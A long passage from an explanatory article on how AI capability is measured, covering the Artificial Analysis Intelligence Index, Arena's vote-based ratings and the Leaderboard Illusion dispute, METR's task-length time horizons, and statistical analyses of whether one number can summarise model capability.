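Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. A rating of 1500 gives a score of 0.5, which adds 7.5 points to the index at a weight of 15%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had October's highest rating, at 1812, which is worth 9.8 points.

With this formula, 100 rating points add 0.75 points to a model's index score. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1500, they would add a full point, so the divisor affects the ranking much as a weight does. The company freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so models added later don't change it. The company may revise the formula's fixed values as models improve.

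### What is the same for every model

Within a benchmark, models get the same tasks, basic instructions and harness. This removes an advantage developers can give themselves in their own tests. It may also disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work with a particular product, such as Claude Code, if customers normally use it there.

Some settings do vary. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for those that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. Models that answer directly can write up to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models can write as much as their developers allow. Effort affects scores more, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max.

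Models that can't process images must still answer all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, and they receive only the text of the 272 that include an image. Their scores therefore reflect the lack of image input as well as weaker reasoning or knowledge. The index consists mainly of English text, and Artificial Analysis reports results in other languages separately.

Each benchmark grades all models the same way, but grading methods differ between benchmarks. The two command-line benchmarks use automatic tests, and AutomationBench-AA checks the final state of the simulated software. On FrontierCode, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together make up 45% of the index, a single OpenAI model is the only AI judge. Relying on one judge is less worrying here than it would be for AA-Briefcase, because much of the judging is comparing an answer with a known one, and FrontierCode also uses automatic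 tests. Still, a mixed panel of judges protects only a small part of the index.

Even when two organisations use the same tasks, their scores may not be comparable. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, sends models the original PDF files and uses a Gemini model as the judge. Artificial Analysis extracts the text before sending it, adds page images for models that can read them, and uses a GPT model as the judge. It advises against comparing the two sets of results.

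### Why scores from different versions can't be compared

Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. One reason for the revisions is that benchmarks become saturated. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped three benchmarks that developers had long cited in their marketing, and version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond. Another reason is that developers can train for known tests. With version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, and version 5 raised it to 60%. Private tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes, so readers have to rely more on the company.

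In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks. That benchmark has had no weight since October.

These revisions can change the picture of a whole industry. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model above 50 in July. Under version 4.3, in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI had one, though no model had become worse. The following scores are for each model's max effort setting where it has one:

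| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 (June–August) | Version 4.3 or 4.3.2 (September–October) | Version 5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 58 | 58 |

Subtracting a constant would not convert scores from one version to another. Claude Fable 5 lost 10 points while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12, which widened the gap between them from 1 point to 3. A model's lead can also change when its own score doesn't. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists the model at 58 under both version 4.3.2 and version 5.0, but GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points between the two versions and nearly caught up.

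Comparing scores from old headlines can wrongly suggest that models have not improved. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 leading with 51 in January. Claude Opus 5 also scored 51 in September, after eight months of rapid progress.

A new version of an index can change models' scores even when the list of benchmarks stays the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the AI graders for three tests and updated the tasks and grading of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than many of the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

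The choice of version also affects broader claims, such as how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Artificial Analysis put this gap at 3 points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5, whose new tests include research workflows on which most open-weight models scored below 10%. The 12-point figure counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The gap was 26 points when only models that people could download were counted as open-weight.

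Artificial Analysis recalculates published scores when it changes versions, so its current table is consistent at any one time. In October it launched a separate Progress Index, which places models on one continuous scale for comparisons over longer periods. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Intelligence Index with 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

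### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena has no answer key. It hides the two models' names, so a developer's reputation doesn't influence the vote. Visitors keep submitting new requests, so there is no fixed list of questions to memorise.

A model's share of wins isn't a fair measure by itself, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every competitor one rating and estimates the chance that one beats another from the difference. On the usual Elo-style scale:

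chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>)

R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two ratings. The formula gives the same S-curve as in the ECI, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance. A lead of 50 points means 57%, a lead of 100 means 64% and a lead of 200 means 76%.

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and no votes compare A with C. The rating model places A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, which gives A a 76% chance of beating C.

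Now suppose 100 visitors do compare A with C, and A wins only 70 times. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The best fit puts neighbouring models about 83 points apart, for example at 1166, 1083 and 1000. As with the ECI, only the differences matter. With these gaps, A should beat B 62% of the time and C 72% of the time, close to the 64% and 70% in the votes.

A rating becomes more precise as votes accumulate. If a model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well established, its rating has a standard error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 3.5 points after 10,000. A 10-point lead can therefore be due to chance when one of the models is new, but meaningful when both have been on the site for months.

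The method also assumes that one number is enough to rate each model. If model A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, perhaps because each is good at different requests, the ratings will not show this. Arena partly addresses the problem by ranking models separately for subjects such as mathematics and creative writing.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Visitors may prefer an answer because of how it looks. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, notes that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tend to do better. An AI company could gain votes by changing how its model formats answers without improving their content.

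Arena's adjustment, which it calls style control, adds two answers' differences in length and formatting to the formula. Arena estimates from all the votes how much these features help an answer win, then calculates the ratings as if both answers had the same length and formatting.

For example, if A wins 60% of its votes against B, its unadjusted lead is about 70 points. Suppose A's answers are usually longer, and the extra length is worth 30 points, as estimated from all the votes. A's adjusted lead is then 40 points, which corresponds to a 56% chance of winning if both answers were equally long.

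The adjustment can remove credit that a model deserves, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete. It also does not correct for features the formula leaves out. If voters like a flattering tone and the formula counts only length, headings, bold text and lists, a flattering model will keep most of the advantage its tone provides.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

The best-known criticism of Arena was that it treated developers unequally. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few developers could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best result and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The paper drew on 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, collected between January 2024 and April 2025, according to a summary by Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

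If 27 equally good variants each get 1,000 votes, each measured rating will have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest will be about 22 points too high on average. This excess is luck, and it shrinks if the chosen version collects enough new votes. But if voters really like some variants more than others, choosing the favourite also brings a lasting gain that a developer able to test only one version can't get.

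*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that Arena showed some models to voters far more often than others. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, or about 0.36% each. More votes make a rating more precise and give the developer more examples of what visitors ask and prefer. In the paper's experiments, training on Arena data improved a model's relative performance on Arena-like requests by up to 112%. The experiments did not measure how much any company gained from the data.

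Several of the paper's authors had an interest in the outcome because, as Willison points out, they had submitted open-weight models to Arena, including Cohere's Command R and Aya Expanse. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show Aya Expanse to voters less often than closed models. Their interest is a reason to check their figures carefully, but it doesn't explain away the private variants.

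Arena, then named LMArena, disputed some of the numbers, including a claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. By its own statistics, the share of open models was 40.9%. The two sides were probably using different definitions of "open". Of the 243 models the paper studied, 83 (34%) were open-weight, which is much closer to Arena's figure than to 8.8%. Correcting this number would weaken the claim that open models were scarce on the site, but it would not answer the complaint about private testing.

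In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also welcomed the feedback and promised improvements. Outsiders can now check part of the record in Arena's public dataset, which covers rankings up to September 2026 and includes the number of votes behind each rating and a measure of the rating's uncertainty. Vote counts can reveal unequal treatment of listed models, but not how many unlisted variants a developer tried before choosing one.

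### Are developers specialising or converging?

If every developer tries to win the same votes, their models might become alike. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, tested this with Arena's data on 422 models from 59 organisations. They first modelled the competition as a mathematical game in which developers divide their investment among abilities to win more comparisons. In this game, developers with similar methods may end up with similar models, but developers can remain different, even under the same ranking, if they differ in which abilities are cheap for them to improve.

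The researchers then looked at eight Arena categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They took the score of each developer's best model in each category and subtracted the model's overall strength and the category's average level. The remainders showed where each developer was unusually strong or weak.

The researchers found no common pattern across the industry. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. Cohere, for instance, was consistently strong in creative writing relative to its overall level. The other 75 changed sides at least once, so most apparent specialities were not permanent. Overall specialisation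 increased at first and later declined.

Developers also tended to improve most where they were behind. For every additional 10 points by which they trailed the leading rival, their next release tended to improve by about 4.8 points more. Some of this could come from measurement error, because a model whose rating was low by chance will probably be followed by one that looks better. Raman and colleagues checked and concluded that measurement error alone did not explain the pattern.

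Overall performance has converged much more clearly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. When the gap is 100 points or less, visitors are expected to prefer the leader's answer at most 64% of the time.

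Gaps on Arena can shrink even when models still differ substantially in capability. Once several models handle ordinary requests well, visitors may struggle to tell which answer is better, especially if checking it requires expertise. On the Intelligence Index, by contrast, open-weight models fell further behind the leader when version 5 made the tests harder. Arena's data are therefore better evidence that voters are coming to like the models equally than that the models can do equally difficult work.

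Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Developers could be copying one another's methods or responding to customers. In their game, though, giving an ability more weight gives every developer more reason to improve it.

Artificial Analysis decides what counts toward its Intelligence Index, while Arena's rankings depend on what visitors ask for and which answers they prefer. In October, GPT-6 Astra had the best scores on research workflows and physics problems, which together make up a quarter of the index but don't count in an Arena ranking of models by the websites they build.

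## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon in a familiar unit, the time human experts need for a task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. An ECI score or an Arena rating, by contrast, means little until it is compared with another model's.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can run. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because many people could split the problems between them. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system where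 each fix exposes a new fault.

Success "half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. When GPT-5's measured horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

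Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart of rising horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do any eight-hour job. The human times it measures tasks by are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than of someone who already knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

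### From human times to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks from three collections. The version of the task set that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 very short software tasks, 157 mostly longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and five AI research problems from RE-Bench.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, its staff usually estimate the time.

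The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(ln h − ln t)</sup>)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. This is the same S-curve that the ECI uses, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR gives less weight to each task in a family of similar ones, so a family of 16 has four times the influence of a standalone task.

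Rearranging the formula gives the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time:

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>

In March 2026, METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 were 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the formula gives the success rates in the middle column below. The last column is for an imaginary model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.

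| Human time for the task | Opus 4.6 (slope 0.6) | Imaginary model (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 33% |

The imaginary model's 80% horizon is three hours, more than twice that of Opus 4.6, so it would be the better choice for short jobs that must be done reliably. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach a 99% success rate.

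### What changed in *Time Horizon 1.1*

For METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, staff added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. The following horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Original suite | *Time Horizon 1.1* |
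|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from about 21 hours to about 12.

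With the new tasks, older models' estimated horizons tended to fall and newer models' to rise, so the trend since 2023 became steeper. The estimated doubling time for the longest horizon fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks part of this apparent acceleration comes from the test, because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Running out of long tasks

By the following month, the enlarged suite was already nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is so high because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's success rate would drop.

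The time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May along with its 16-hour warning, was even harder to estimate. METR put it at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five tasks in the suite were at least 16 hours long.

Critics object that intervals this wide make it impossible to rank the best models. Cotra, who works at METR, largely agrees, calling it "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels at the current range", but argues that the results on individual tasks are informative. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. That is strong evidence that the model could do some day-long software tasks, even if its exact horizon is unknown.

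The intervals may also exaggerate the doubt about which model is ahead. They account for how results might change if METR had chosen different tasks, but tasks that happened to suit AI would probably raise every model's horizon. Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids some of this shared error. For example, on the six public METR tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a perfect score, Opus 4.6 did better on five and the same on the sixth. Six tasks are too few to settle much, but the same comparison is possible across the whole suite.

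### How much the assumptions matter

In a note from March 2026, METR tested how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move its results. It concentrated on Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correcting for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
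| Using only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Using only private tasks and correcting human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is strange because turning failures into successes lowered the model's horizon. The standard curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the fitted curve flattens and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which cuts the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

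The estimate drops on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of those five, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

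The human times are also rough. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably shorter than METR estimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the times, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to times with no error. It considers the result very uncertain and could not rule out that the horizons should be reduced by anywhere from nothing to 60%.

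All the results in the table fall inside the published interval, though the last one only barely does. According to the note, the choice of tasks matters more than any of these changes to the analysis. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The January figures above predate that correction.

The published horizons could also be too low, because METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow, so the growth trend is more reliable than any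 single horizon estimate.

A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but climbed at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hour was within the range where difficulty hardly changes.

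### The November 2026 suite

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range of task lengths that METR can measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. No task in the old suite was that long, so METR can now measure models that it previously could not. However, the human times for the new suite are mostly estimates, and errors in them affect the strongest models most.

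METR also added tasks that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, although they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to show how quickly models are improving at this kind of work.

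Programming jobs with an exact target are at the other extreme. In April, METR published early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which agents completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including one to recreate a 16,000-line program. The best measured horizon on METR's main suite at the time was about 12 hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a time horizon is only meaningful if the kind of work is specified.

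### Converting ECI points into hours

Models that do well on the ECI also tend to have long time horizons. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the logarithm of METR's horizons, a straight line accounted for 85% of the variation. This relationship is the basis for converting one measure into the other, using Epoch AI's figure of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon.

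The rate depends on which version of METR's suite is used to measure the horizons. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by about 24 points. Over that period, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on METR's original suite, or once every 5.2 points, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. On *Time Horizon 1.1* it doubled 5.9 times, or once every 4 points.

This difference matters for models beyond the range of the original data. In September, Claude Fable 5 was 12.5 points above GPT-5, which has a horizon of 214 minutes. Fable 5's horizon would be about 20 hours if the horizon doubles every 5 points, and about 31 hours if it doubles every 4. Neither estimate accounts for the uncertainty in the two models' scores.

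*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from the ECI with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives those internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Conversion errors could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Most of it probably comes from differences in the work, since OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the tidier tasks in METR's original suite.

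## Can one number stand for capability?

The ECI and the Intelligence Index each reduce a model's results to one number. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the ECI to an IQ test because the ECI is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. This requires three things to be true. Models that do well on one benchmark must tend to do well on others. One underlying ability must cause this pattern, rather than several that developers happen to improve at the same time. That ability must also carry over to work outside benchmarks.

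There is good evidence that benchmark scores rise and fall together, but much less about how well they predict performance on real work.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured agreement between benchmarks with rank correlation, which compares how two benchmarks rank the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. The median across all pairs was 0.73. Epoch AI then sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so benchmarks agree almost as well across categories as within them.

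Some of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Suppose two benchmarks rank six models, two from each of three generations. Both rank each generation above the one before, but they disagree about which model is better within each generation. Their rank correlation is still 0.83. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. The correlations are therefore good evidence that newer models are better across benchmarks, but weaker evidence about how two models released in the same month compare.

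The ECI also correlates closely with Arena's ratings, which is a tougher check because the ECI doesn't use votes. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test outdated models, compared the two scales for 53 models and found a correlation of 0.93 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.96) and a rank correlation of 0.92. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a weaker match between the Intelligence Index and Arena's text ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across 20 models. The Intelligence Index had a rank correlation of 0.97 with GPQA Diamond, though that benchmark was part of the index until version 4.2.

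In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks themselves, which avoided the patchy coverage of most such comparisons. They dropped benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, leaving 48 for the analysis. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. Of the four kinds of capability in the study, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

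The researchers also used answers to individual questions to compare two ways of estimating ability for each pair of benchmarks: one ability per model across both, or a separate ability for each. They checked which better predicted answers they had held back. Separate abilities improved predictions very little for a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, and no more than for two reasoning benchmarks. The main findings held when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so the wide spread of model ages can't be the whole explanation.

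General ability affects scores even on tests designed to measure something else. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but models' accuracy on it correlates more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

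Benchmarks can also agree because they are scored in similar ways. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, those with an AI judge and all others, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. This could matter for the Intelligence Index, where one OpenAI model is the only AI judge for benchmarks that make up 45% of the total.

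Safety benchmarks do not follow this pattern. Benchmarks of bias often agreed only weakly with each other, and so did benchmarks of refusing harmful requests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked suspicious. A capability index can't replace these safety measurements.

### One large factor and a small second one

Desai and colleagues used only benchmarks in which a model gives one answer to one request, so their results don't show whether working as an agent depends on the same ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers both single-answer and agent benchmarks, and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to look for further factors.

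PCA treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. It finds the line through these points along which the models differ most. A model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its scores, called the first component. PCA then finds the line at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining difference, and so on. If one ability determined all the scores apart from noise, the points would lie near a single line, and the later components would be no larger than expected by chance.

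Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest tier, so it works much like an average. Epoch AI compared the other components with those from random data of the same shape. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI also filled gaps in the table using the scores of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

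The second component gave positive weights to tests of agent tasks, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and the hardest mathematics. When the article's author showed the list to a colleague, the colleague replied, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

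Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for particular subjects. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one subject. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

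These indices confirm the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models in most generations have done better at software than their general scores predict. They have done worse at mathematics, though that gap may be closing, since it was less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, is stronger in mathematics than in software, with scores of 170 and 164 and an overall score of 166. On a benchmark where a model at 166 would be expected to score 50%, a model at 170 would be expected to score 58% if the benchmark had WeirdML's gentle slope and 70% if it had ARC-AGI's steep one. This difference is enough to matter to someone choosing a model for mathematical work.

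Epoch AI scales all its subject indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI, so they can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software since 2023. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build the cybersecurity index.

### What the large factor could mean

Epoch AI offers a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation for the first component. In the deep explanation, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

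The explanations differ in what they predict for tasks that no developer has worked on. If one deep ability exists, a model with a high ECI should do well on those tasks too. If not, the index mainly reflects where developers have put their effort. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. A benchmark of very unusual tasks would be a better test, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what was in its training data.

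The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival evaluation method, objects to PCA and related methods because they detect only how the models in a dataset differ. If all the models have an ability, or none do, it explains no variation and doesn't appear as a factor. All current language models can write grammatical English, for example, so grammar wouldn't appear however important it is. The result therefore depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data, and one earlier study of language models found one factor while another found three. IQ research has less trouble with this because the structure of human abilities changes little from decade to decade.

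This objection means that the first component shows how recent models differ from one another but gives little information about how many abilities they have. The objection is weaker against using the ECI to rank those models.

The ADeLe Team define 18 abilities in advance, including attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge, rather than deriving factors from the data. They rate how much of each ability a task demands and compare this with a model's ability profile. They tested the method on kinds of task that were new to it, using 15 models from around 2024 and earlier. For pairs of tasks in which a model solved one and failed the other, the method gave the solved task a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

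Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions and fitted a general ability that affects performance on every question, plus several further abilities. Their method used a new model's answers to just 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 unseen tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. A version with only one ability was less accurate. Still, 16 questions would not be enough to predict so many scores this well unless the tasks had a great deal in common. The main analysis left out reasoning models, and the unseen tasks were also parts of benchmarks.

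### Where people fit on the scale

A single capability scale cannot accurately place both people and many models, a problem that is easy to miss when comparing only models. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but do no better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. In the ECI formula, a higher capability always means a higher expected score on every benchmark. Ranking an average person above one of these models therefore gives the wrong order on GPQA, and ranking the person below it gives the wrong order on ARC-AGI.

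A rebuilt version of the index from September 2026 includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four axes came out of the data, and the researchers named them after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

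| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
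| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because these tests were last run on models from 2024 or earlier |

The science result is less impressive than it looks, because every model since 2023 scores above every group of people on that axis, including models that no one would call better scientists than the experts. The researchers think the benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field.

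The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a single axis did, and the improvement was about 30 times the margin of error. Part of it probably comes from the people, whom a single axis fits worst, so the improvement doesn't show how much the extra axes help when comparing AI models.

The extra detail also requires more data than is available. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the same calculation produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on older ones.

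Even then, four of the ten runs fit the scores as well as the other six but placed the groups of people differently. In those four, the leading models were still below average people in fluid intelligence. The rebuild is strong evidence that one axis can't rank people and models together, but it doesn't settle where people belong. Epoch AI claims only that the ECI's scale reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not how hard they are for people.

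### Tuning and faulty questions

An index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, including scores that developers have raised by tuning models to particular tests. Epoch AI has been able to look for such tuning on FrontierMath because OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has seen only part of it. OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions.

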